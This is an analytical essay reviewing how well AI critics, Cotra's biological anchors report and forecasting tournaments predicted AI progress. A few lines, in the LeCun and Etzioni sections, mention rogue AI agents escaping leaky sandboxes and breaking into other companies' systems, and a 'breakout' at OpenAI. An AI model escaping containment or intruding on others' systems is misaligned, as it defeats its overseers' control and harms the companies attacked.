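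Etzioni expected that after a canary died, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and agree on limits. The critic replied that if a dead canary means human-level AI is close, there may not be much time left, and compared waiting until then to refusing to fund disease control until an epidemic has started.

### LeCun on what language models can't learn

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on deep learning, is sceptical of language models, though not of neural networks in general. He made a specific prediction about language models that proved wrong. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that everyone knows an object on a table will move if you push the table. He thought that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Models were answering such questions correctly by the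 following year.

In talks in 2023 LeCun gave a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability

(1 − *e*)^*n*

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 1,000 tokens has about one chance in 23,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. The argument failed as a general limit on language models, because models now notice and correct many of their own mistakes and complete programming jobs and mathematical proofs that run to many thousands of tokens.

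LeCun's claims about the physical world have held up better. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese article on his remarks in Seoul that October, reports that he pointed out that no robot can do a task without training and that no car is fully self-driving, though a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice. He accepted that language models are good at programming and mathematics, which he said involve predictable sequences, unlike most of the real world. That is a large exception for a technology he considers a dead end, as *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes. He left Meta to build "world models", which learn to predict the results of actions. Whether language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI remains open, partly because he set no deadline.

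LeCun told Fortune that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed the recent incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments where developers test agents (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). This argument doesn't depend on slow AI progress, so his mistake about the table doesn't refute it. But a leaky sandbox explains only how the agents got out, not why they then broke into other companies.

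### Marcus and the wall

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the best-known case that progress was about to slow. He had argued for decades that AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic. He and a colleague had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued, "drink it. You are now dead." He also cited a 2021 contest at the dungeon game NetHack, in which a program made entirely of hand-written rules beat the best neural network by about three to one.

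| Claim in March 2022 | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scaling may already be near "a point of diminishing returns" | Wrong in the sense that mattered, since GPT-4 was much better a year later |
| Deep learning struggles even with arithmetic | Out of date, since AI has proved new theorems |
| Larger models become more fluent but no more trustworthy | Too strong, but models still make things up |
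| A household robot that safely follows varied requests is nowhere near | Right so far |
| AI will very likely need symbols as well as networks | Disputed |

Marcus's claim of diminishing returns was literally true before he wrote the essay, because OpenAI's scaling curve already implied them. But he offered it as a reason to expect little more progress from scaling, and a great deal more followed. Developers didn't get all of that progress by making text predictors bigger, which counts in his favour.

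The last claim is disputed because language models now use calculators, run programs and submit proofs to checking software. Marcus can fairly call this a combination of neural networks and symbolic methods. His opponents can reply that the network learned when to use these tools and that nobody had to program rules of reasoning into it.

Marcus has since described the essay more narrowly. He told Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling would not lead to AGI, a claim without a deadline. In his own review two years later, *Deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he wrote that he would "absolutely raise the same concerns". When Marcus claimed in a later post that Sam Altman had moved towards his view, a reader objected that GPT-4 had appeared only a year after the essay. The reader has the stronger argument, because Marcus wrote in the essay that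 models "may already be running into scaling limits".

In the essay, Marcus worries about crashes, falsehoods and bad medical advice, but not about machines taking control. Despite his doubts about the technology, he signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

### Hinton's radiologists

Mainstream experts also sometimes overestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus pointed out in 2022 that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. Hinton may have been more accurate about image analysis than about the whole job. Etzioni, no enthusiast, wrote in 2020 that AI could already analyse medical images with superhuman accuracy, but that this was a small part of what a doctor does. Hospitals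 that had followed Hinton's advice would have run short of radiologists, who take years to train.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, tried to explain such mistakes in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, written a few months before ChatGPT came out. They thought deep learning researchers believed that any new problem could be solved with enough training examples, and so paid too little attention to how problems differ. Many researchers had also spent decades proving sceptics of neural networks wrong, and had learned to ignore them. The researchers knew little about the professions they expected to replace. And because they had mostly worked on things like advertising, where errors do little harm, they were used to calling a problem solved once a program did well on a test.

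This explains the radiology forecast well, but it was a worse guide to later progress in language, where researchers who trusted the general method were right. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that the discussion of AGI had "lost touch with reality", and dismissed without argument the idea that existing methods plus more hardware might be enough. Their later position, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), is more careful. They argue against treating AI as a potential superintelligence, but they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so they aren't predicting that little will change.

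Hinton still expected a lot from deep learning in November 2020, when he said that it was "going to be able to do everything". But he was not yet publicly warning that human-level AI might come soon and destroy us, and in 2015 he had told the New Yorker that it would come no sooner than 2070. According to the discussion under *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, he said in a 2023 interview that he became concerned while working on a learning method closer to the brain's, when he realized that the standard method for training neural networks would always be better. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as putting the existential threat at "more than 50%" in 2024.

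### Telling the two kinds of critic apart

People could also worry about AI risk without expecting AI soon. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) presents the views of two people who wanted more research on the danger but expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They thought the safety work might take decades.

| | Little concern about catastrophe | Serious concern about catastrophe |
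|---|---|---|
| **Expected fast progress** | Ng, 2016: AI "will replace jobs in the next couple of years"<br>Hinton, 2020: deep learning will "do everything" | Hinton, 2024: risk of "more than 50%" |
| **Expected slow progress** | Matthews, 2015: "you could use this logic to defend just about anything"<br>Etzioni, 2020: "decades away" from a five-year-old's abilities<br>Marcus, 2022: "a long way" from understanding language<br>LeCun, 2026: "zero concerns" | The World Economic Forum's two writers, 2014: "later timelines" than AI scientists<br>Russell, 2016: "more than 25 years" |

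LeCun fits his cell least well, because he expects little from language models but a lot from other neural networks. Matthews is there mainly because of his own later account, in which he recalls that he could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, while a machine able to outsmart a person seemed "something else altogether". *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) reprints his 2015 line, but that line is part of his objection to tiny probabilities and contains no forecast.

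Defenders of the AI risk community can fairly reply that some critics rejected the risk because they thought capable AI was remote, so a failed forecast counts against their dismissal. Suppose one critic gives a 1% chance that powerful AI arrives within twenty years and a 30% chance of catastrophe if it does. Another gives 60% and 0.5%. Both put the total risk at 0.3%. If powerful AI then arrives, the first critic's estimate should rise to 30%, but the second's only to 0.5%.

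Some critics' arguments would lose much of their force if powerful AI were to arrive next year. Phrases like "far future" and "too early" are signs that an argument depends on timing. Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* reports Etzioni's view that AI has a long way to go before people "can or should worry". In 2020 he made the condition explicit when he wrote of Ng's remark about Mars, "Until the canaries start dying, he is entirely correct." The canaries are warning signs of powerful AI, and at least one has since appeared, so the dismissal no longer holds by Etzioni's own test. Much of Ng's argument fails for the same reason, except for his doubts about sentience. LeCun's argument about sandboxes doesn't depend on timing, and neither does Matthews's objection to tiny probabilities, though that objection doesn't apply to someone who thinks the probability is large.

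Critics can also change their reasons. In early 2026 Etzioni told GeekWire that AI agents were "power tools, but still tools", and that reliable ones were some way off. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, describes a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark. They disagreed about whether the breakout at OpenAI was rogue AI or human error, but agreed that companies can't regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. The claim that AI is a tool is about control, so it could be true however capable AI becomes. Etzioni's earlier forecasts are not evidence for this claim, which has to be supported by evidence about how AI agents behave.

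## The biological anchors report

Some of the people who took AI risk most seriously thought powerful AI was decades away. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, the AI risk community's largest funder, asked its analyst Ajeya Cotra to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. The term means AI with economic effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She gave it a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her report became the community's standard work on AI timelines, though some prominent members attacked it. Cotra published her inputs as well as her dates, so later writers could check which inputs were wrong.

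### From a brain to a date

Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. Cotra also estimated the far larger amount of compute needed to train one. Alexander (2022) explains her method in *Biological Anchors*. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Estimate how much computing the human brain does. Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy analyst, put it between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, with 10¹⁵ in the middle.
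2. Assume that an AI would be about ten times less efficient, so it needs 10¹⁶ operations per second to run.
3. Convert that into the size of a neural network, about 10¹⁵ parameters, which is several thousand times larger than GPT-3.
4. Use trends from existing networks to estimate the compute needed to train it.
5. Reduce that figure each year as algorithms improve.
6. Find the year in which some developer could afford the training run, given cheaper computing and larger budgets.

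The fourth step depends heavily on what Cotra called the horizon, roughly how long a model has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A slot machine player gets feedback in a second, while someone starting a company may wait ten years. The longer the horizon, the more compute each training example uses. A program might learn to write books by practising on single sentences, or it might have to write whole books and have each one judged. Cotra didn't claim to know which, so she modelled horizons of minutes, hours and years. Each step up multiplied the compute needed by a thousand or more.

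She also tried three other comparisons. A child's brain does about 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 10⁹ seconds before adulthood, or 10²⁴ operations. That is probably too low, because it is only about three times what it took to train GPT-3. It also leaves out evolution, which had already shaped the child's brain. Cotra therefore estimated the computing done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals and 10⁵ operations per second each to get 10⁴¹. This treats every animal as a nematode worm, because larger animals add very little to the total. Finally, she treated the human genome as a network with about 750 million parameters, reasoning that evolution only had to find a genome, not a whole brain.

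| Comparison | Weight | Median compute needed with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Time for better algorithms to halve it | Most that algorithms could save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| A human childhood | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
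| All of evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| The genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |

The weights add up to 90%. Epoch AI explains that Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six comparisons were much too low.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, and Cotra expected that number to double every two and a half years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. After that, she had spending double every two years until it reached about 1% of a country's economic output. For the medium horizon, a rough version of her calculation looks like this:

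| Year | Compute needed (FLOP) | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the run | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10¹⁷ | $300,000 trillion | $3 million |
| 2030 | 9 × 10³² | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $590 trillion | $6 billion |
| 2040 | 3 × 10³¹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $1.2 trillion | $180 billion |
| 2044 | 3 × 10³¹ | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | $390 billion | $430 billion |

On these numbers, someone could afford the run in about 2044. Cotra's overall median was later because the long-horizon and evolution comparisons need far more compute, and the last 10% adds almost nothing to the early years.

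Alexander tested how much the answer depended on the inputs by changing several at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This made the forecast look more robust than it was. He assumed that algorithms would improve faster, but also that hardware would improve more slowly and budgets would be smaller, so the changes partly cancelled out.

### Cotra's revisions and Davidson's model

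When Cotra released the report in September 2020, she called her estimates "very much in flux" in the accompanying note, *Draft report on AI timelines*. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled her original forecast as roughly a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She revised it to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

The most important reason was a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 Cotra had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough. If that made the field progress ten times faster, a model that could do other scientific research would soon follow. She thought a model might learn to do AI research with only short-horizon training, which takes much less computing. She had also found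 that a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computing as she had assumed.

Cotra said these changes came more from thinking and talking than from events. That counts somewhat against the 2020 report, because most of the reasoning had been available when she wrote it. She also acknowledged social pressure to shorten her timelines. For two years she had constantly heard that they were too long and almost never that they were too short, although she thought most economists and machine learning researchers would have called them too short.

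Tom Davidson, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). Cotra had assumed that hardware and algorithms would keep improving on trend, regardless of what AI could do. In Davidson's model, AI takes over part of the research as it improves, which speeds up progress in both, and investors spend more once they see what it can do. According to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

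Davidson also forecast the speed of takeoff. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another of Alexander's reviews, gives his estimate as about three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. His central assumption was that this would require a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, which would take about seven years at 3.6-fold growth a year. His three-year estimate therefore depended on AI and extra investment speeding up that growth considerably.

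Cotra has since revised her dates again. She now sees a 50% chance of reaching a milestone substantially weaker than transformative AI by 2031 or 2032. In her 2020 model, the chance of transformative AI itself by then was about 10%.

### Which inputs were wrong

Alexander reviewed the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. Most of the comparison applies to Cotra as well.

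| Yearly growth | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training runs | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute (the two multiplied) | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The figure of 3.6 appears twice by coincidence. Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computing. Alexander considers this impressive because few people in 2020 expected companies to spend so much on data centres. Cotra and Davidson didn't account for longer training runs, but their big mistake was about algorithms.

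A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose transformative AI needs twelve orders of magnitude (a trillion times) more effective compute than GPT-3. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the wait is

years = 12 / log₁₀(*g*)

| Inputs | Yearly growth | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 17.9 |
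| Algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.0 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

Counting from 2020, the date moves from about 2042 to about 2032, and correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone accounts for most of that change. But the example assumes that one gap is correct, while Cotra's comparisons differed by thirteen orders of magnitude. It also assumes constant growth. Closing the gap in 11.7 years would take about three million times GPT-3's physical compute, or 10³⁰ FLOP, and Crox expects electricity to become a serious constraint at around 10²⁹. Cotra had allowed for such limits by assuming slower growth in spending after 2025.

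She had also put a ceiling on algorithmic progress. For the medium horizon, she thought better algorithms could cut the compute needed by a factor of 1,000 at most. At threefold progress a year, algorithms would reach that ceiling in a little over six years, by late 2026. So her model would need a much higher ceiling as well as the right growth rate.

Alexander writes that when Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave AGI in 2030, but those numbers account for only part of the change. Crox started from a version that predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040, and the new growth rates moved that to late 2034. He then made a second adjustment, which he called more debatable. He guessed that the AI systems of 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and used this to cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. With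 both changes the central date was late 2028, and he averaged several scenarios to get 2030. In the most aggressive scenario, AI would do every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

Crox's growth figures also differ from Alexander's. Crox gives 2.5-fold a year for the original model and about 12-fold for the measurements, which would make the error larger.

No one yet knows when AGI will arrive. Alexander judges the 2050s implausible partly because most people who follow the subject now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and he says a date of 2030 "matches the current vibes". The corrected model uses measured growth rates, but its date for AGI is still a forecast, and its agreement with newer opinions doesn't show that it is right.

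### Why the estimate for algorithms was so low

Cotra warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. The most efficient needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every sixteen months.

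That is progress of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can aim at a simple test like image recognition but not at a model that nobody has built. She also thought such a model might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. In the simplified example, using the 1.7-fold figure unchanged would have shortened the wait from 21.6 years to about 18, compared with 13 at the measured rate. Her adjustment accounts for less than half of the error, and the rest came from the 1.7-fold figure itself.

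Later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on some tasks than others. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had already made most of the simple improvements, while language models had much more room to improve.

Newer evidence suggests that even threefold a year may be too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, if physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the gap in the example closes in nine years. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also says that Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026,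 including some of the most advanced, and that public estimates have usually been too high.

A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 330 times as much compute as GPT-3. Over six years, that is growth of about 2.6-fold a year, slower than the 3.6-fold in Alexander's table and slightly slower than Cotra and Davidson forecast. Other companies may have trained larger models, but if they didn't, the 2020 report was about right on physical compute and even further off on algorithms than Alexander thought. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research, so his figures don't mean that a small team with clever ideas could have done the same.

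In *Open Thread 422*, a post on his blog, Alexander passed on another criticism from a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph. It concerns the starting level, not the growth figures. Cotra had estimated how far AI lagged behind the brain partly by comparing other machines with living things, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020 in particular. If the starting level really belonged to 2015 or 2025, it would be wrong by a factor of about 240 at threefold progress a year. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

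Two earlier critics had come close to finding the main error. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that the model was an elaborate way of assuming that computers would keep getting cheaper. If they do, there will eventually be enough computing power for almost any method, however wasteful. Alexander never fully understood this objection, and the assumption about cheaper hardware has not turned out to be the weak point. But Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". This complaint was correct, but readers couldn't tell from it whether her dates were too early or too late.

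Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI testing group Apollo Research, expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, although he had two more years of data. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for the pace of algorithmic progress and the price of computing, without allowing for uncertainty about either. If Cotra had given even a one-in-four chance to threefold progress, her probability for the early 2030s would have been much higher than roughly 10%.

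### Yudkowsky's criticism and the reply about bounds

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI programs use computing power in such different ways that knowing how much one needs barely helps us estimate how much the other needs. He thought Moravec had made the same mistake. In his view, nobody could know that a given amount of compute would produce a given level of intelligence, and the first AGI might not even have the properties Cotra was estimating.

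Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that people always predict human-level AI about thirty years from the time they are writing. Cotra's median in 2020 was around 2050, which suggested to him that a model with so many adjustable inputs had simply produced the date people find comfortable. When pressed, he said her timelines were too long, because researchers would probably find a better method long before the expensive one became affordable.

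Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's directors, had already summarized the report for general readers in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). His figures differ slightly from Alexander's: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. He replied to Yudkowsky that the method was better at setting an upper limit on the date than at pinpointing it. If developers could build transformative AI by brute force in some year, they would probably have built it by then, either that way or by a cheaper method. Cotra therefore did not need to assume that they would use deep learning.

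Karnofsky responded to the Platt's law objection by saying that his own median was forty years away and that others had used the same report to reach estimates of fifteen years or less. He also thought Moravec's forecasts had held up well, so he didn't see the comparison with him as a criticism.

Cotra recommended reading her probabilities as "a rough central estimate". She thought the possibility of cheaper methods made them too low, but that other obstacles might make them too high. Transformative AI in 2032 would not contradict the report if it only set a limit, but a limit twenty years too late is not much help to someone deciding how urgent a problem is. Karnofsky wrote in his summary that the report seemed more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive, but he kept his own dates close to Cotra's because he preferred to err on the conservative side.

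Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, but less clearly right about the reasons. He suspected that the exact GPT design, enlarged to the size of a brain, would do about as well as GPT-4, "but not much better". Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4. This isn't a strict test, because developers have changed the training methods and nobody has built a network that large, but a reader who believed him would have expected much less from scaling. Alexander points out in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the new kind of AI Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. Progress has mostly followed measurable trends, as Cotra assumed it would.

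Alexander still gives Yudkowsky credit for arguing that AI would come early, either because deep learning would work quickly or because somebody would replace it. Having two possible routes made early AI more likely than either route alone would, so this was a good reason to expect AI before 2050. But it doesn't show that Yudkowsky foresaw deep learning's quick progress, and he had mostly argued that something else would replace it.

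### The charge about funding

Yudkowsky returned to the report in a December 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He accused Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists more generally, of having overestimated how far off AI was and underestimated the chance that it would kill everyone. He said that these beliefs had determined what got funded, and that the people who held them had promoted them in public at the expense of views he considered saner. Cotra's report was his main example on timelines.

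He asked people with inside knowledge to correct him, but he would not count private disagreement. He wanted evidence that people with shorter timelines or greater fears had been able to direct substantial money or publicity before ChatGPT came out. He also did not accept as a defence that Cotra had given early dates a 10% probability. He imagined a ship that has hit an iceberg, where someone is shouting at the passengers to get to the lifeboats. A man in an expensive suit then stands up and announces that, by his analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of taking on enough water to sink within a week.

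Some replies gave dates. Yudkowsky had singled out effective altruists in Oxford, and one commenter had run a private exercise there in 2017 with eight people, many of them well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute. Their median dates for AGI ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the median of those dates was 2034. This is good evidence of what those eight people believed, but it doesn't answer the charge about publicity, because nobody had published the numbers.

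In other replies, one person had the impression that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and greater danger than its official-looking reports suggested, because staff thought they could do the most good there. Another, who had helped build Davidson's model, confirmed that a basic version existed by December 2021, a year before ChatGPT. A third recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy, who took short timelines seriously but didn't want to say so openly for fear of attracting more companies to AI. That recollection partly supports Yudkowsky. It suggests that people near Open Philanthropy had shorter timelines, but also that outsiders would not have heard about them.

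The documents from 2020 and 2021 also give mixed evidence. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra asked readers not to share her main graphs widely, because her conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". But a year later Karnofsky told a general audience that he found her forecast the most informative. Yudkowsky's claim that the funder's leaders promoted a median of around 2050 is therefore well supported. It is harder to tell whether that median determined the grants, because the evidence in the discussion is mostly people's memories.

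Several people also asked how Yudkowsky's own forecasts had done. He answered that it is better to say "I don't know" than to say a lot of wrong things. That may be good advice, but it also means that readers mostly can't measure his errors as they can Cotra's. He never published a probability distribution to compare with hers. In 2017 he accepted an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that the world would end by 2030, though Alexander notes that he wasn't being entirely serious. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, he guessed that AGI would take "*surprisingly* long from here", and that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten.

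### Whether the forecast has failed

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post defended Cotra's dates by appealing to her definition of transformative AI. She defined it as software that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold if people used it everywhere it was profitable, matching the Industrial Revolution's rise from about 0.1% a year to 1%. The world economy now grows by 2% or 3% a year, so growth would have to reach 20% or 30%, enough to double output in four years or less. The commenter thought a median of around 2050 was still reasonable for something so extreme, but expected it in about 2045.

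This is a fair objection to people who treat the report as refuted. Growth has not reached 20% a year, but a forecast that gives transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052 can't be refuted in 2026. Many of the report's critics are also talking about AGI, which could arrive some years before the economy speeds up. However, Cotra's definition refers to what the software would do if people used it wherever it was profitable, so a system could qualify as transformative even if adoption were slow. Economic growth could therefore look normal for a while after transformative AI arrived.

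The defence also applies only to the dates. Cotra was wrong about algorithms even if 2052 turns out to be a good guess. In that case, another error must have cancelled that one out. She might, for example, have underestimated how much compute is needed or how hard it is to automate physical work.

### The same spreadsheet, twenty years apart

Nearly everyone in this dispute belonged to the AI risk community or worked closely with it. Paul Christiano helped Cotra with the report, and in his *Takeoff speeds report* Davidson thanks Yudkowsky and Karnofsky for comments. So the community as a whole can't take credit for Yudkowsky's view that Cotra's dates were too late without also taking responsibility for those dates.

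The method left a lot of room for disagreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster in the community, recalls changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right when it came out, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, people are starting from an intuition and finding inputs to match it. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions. He admitted that people generally fit models to what they already believe, but said a model is still useful for working out what those beliefs imply.

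A commenter on Alexander's review raised a similar suspicion about Cotra, that social pressure had largely settled her answer in advance. The commenter suggested that if she had used a faster rate for algorithms, she might have adjusted something else to get back to a respectable date. Alexander doubted this, because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress had been available. The commenter pointed out that in 2022 she had found several other ways to shorten her timelines without simply raising that rate. Neither of them can prove what would have happened. Cotra was open about her inputs, which made this argument possible and allowed Crox and Alexander to find the mistake.

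The community's advantage over mainstream experts is smaller here than people might expect. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, only nine years after Cotra's median for transformative AI. Their target was arguably stricter, which would explain some of the difference. A clear gap opened only in 2022, when Cotra moved to 2040 and the researchers stayed at 2060. Her report was the community's most carefully documented forecast in 2020, and its date was much closer to the researchers' than to Kokotajlo's.

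## Forecasts scored against each other, 2021 to 2025

Cotra and the researchers in Grace's surveys answered different questions, so their forecasts can't be scored against each other. Since 2021, several contests have asked different groups for probabilities on the same questions, many of which now have answers. These contests come closest to a direct test of who forecasts AI better, although none was designed to compare the AI risk community with mainstream AI researchers.

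### Steinhardt's contest and the jump on MATH

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley who works on AI safety, began one of the first of these forecasts in mid-2021. He asked professional forecasters to predict the best scores on two tests: MMLU, a broad exam, and MATH, a set of problems from high school mathematics competitions. The best program at the time solved about 7% of MATH. The forecasters' median for June 2022 was 12.7%, and they expected about 52% by June 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly high. On June 30, 2022, Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific text, which scored 50.3%, close to what the forecasters had expected three years later. They did better on MMLU, where they predicted 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%.

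*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that in Steinhardt's follow-up for 2023, forecasters again underestimated progress, and experts underestimated it by more. This counts against the mainstream, but it doesn't clearly favour the AI risk community, because Steinhardt, who worried about AI more than most professors did, at first thought in 2021 that the forecasters were expecting too much progress.

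Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis by Open Philanthropy, found no sign of a general bias in a contest on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. Outcomes were spread evenly across the predicted ranges, whereas most would have landed near the fast end if the forecasters had been too cautious.

The same analysis compares that contest with one from late 2019 and early 2020, whose participants were top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. On questions with numerical answers, the earlier group had an average log score of 1.766, against 0.701 for the later one. A log score is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. But only 11 of the earlier group's numerical questions had resolved, those questions may have been easier, and the average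 combines the safety experts with the other forecasters.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest contest was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. FRI's chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who were generalists with a proven record on short-range questions, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. They made forecasts, explained their reasoning in writing, debated with teammates and revised their forecasts. FRI offered prizes for persuasive reasoning. It couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy on long-range questions, so it paid participants for predicting each other's answers.

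By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved. On these questions, "experts" means the AI experts.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
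| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes a higher probability than the other group did. Multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities gives about 65 to 1. If the questions were independent, a reader who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be the better guide to AI should now favour the experts by those odds.

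The questions are far from independent, though. Multiplying the experts' four probabilities gives about a 1 in 500 chance that all four things would happen, and multiplying the superforecasters' gives about 1 in 32,000. Hardly anyone in either group would have accepted such a low figure. A forecaster who learned that language models had done far better than expected on MATH would have raised the chance of Olympiad gold, because the same improvements help with both. If one surprise about language models explains all four results, they count as one question, and the evidence favors the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If there were two separate surprises, it favors them by about 8 to 1.

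Both groups also did badly. If the outcomes are treated as four yes-or-no questions, the experts had a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82, both worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The participants had some warning, because Minerva's result on MATH came out in the tournament's first month.

The groups also forecast the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 review by Scott Alexander, cites a leak that put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million, so the superforecasters' figure was already too low with more than a year to go. The experts' median was $65 million. They had started much higher and lowered their estimate during the discussions, which seem to have made them less accurate on this question.

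### Equal accuracy over all 38 questions

The experts' lead disappears when all the resolved questions are counted. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

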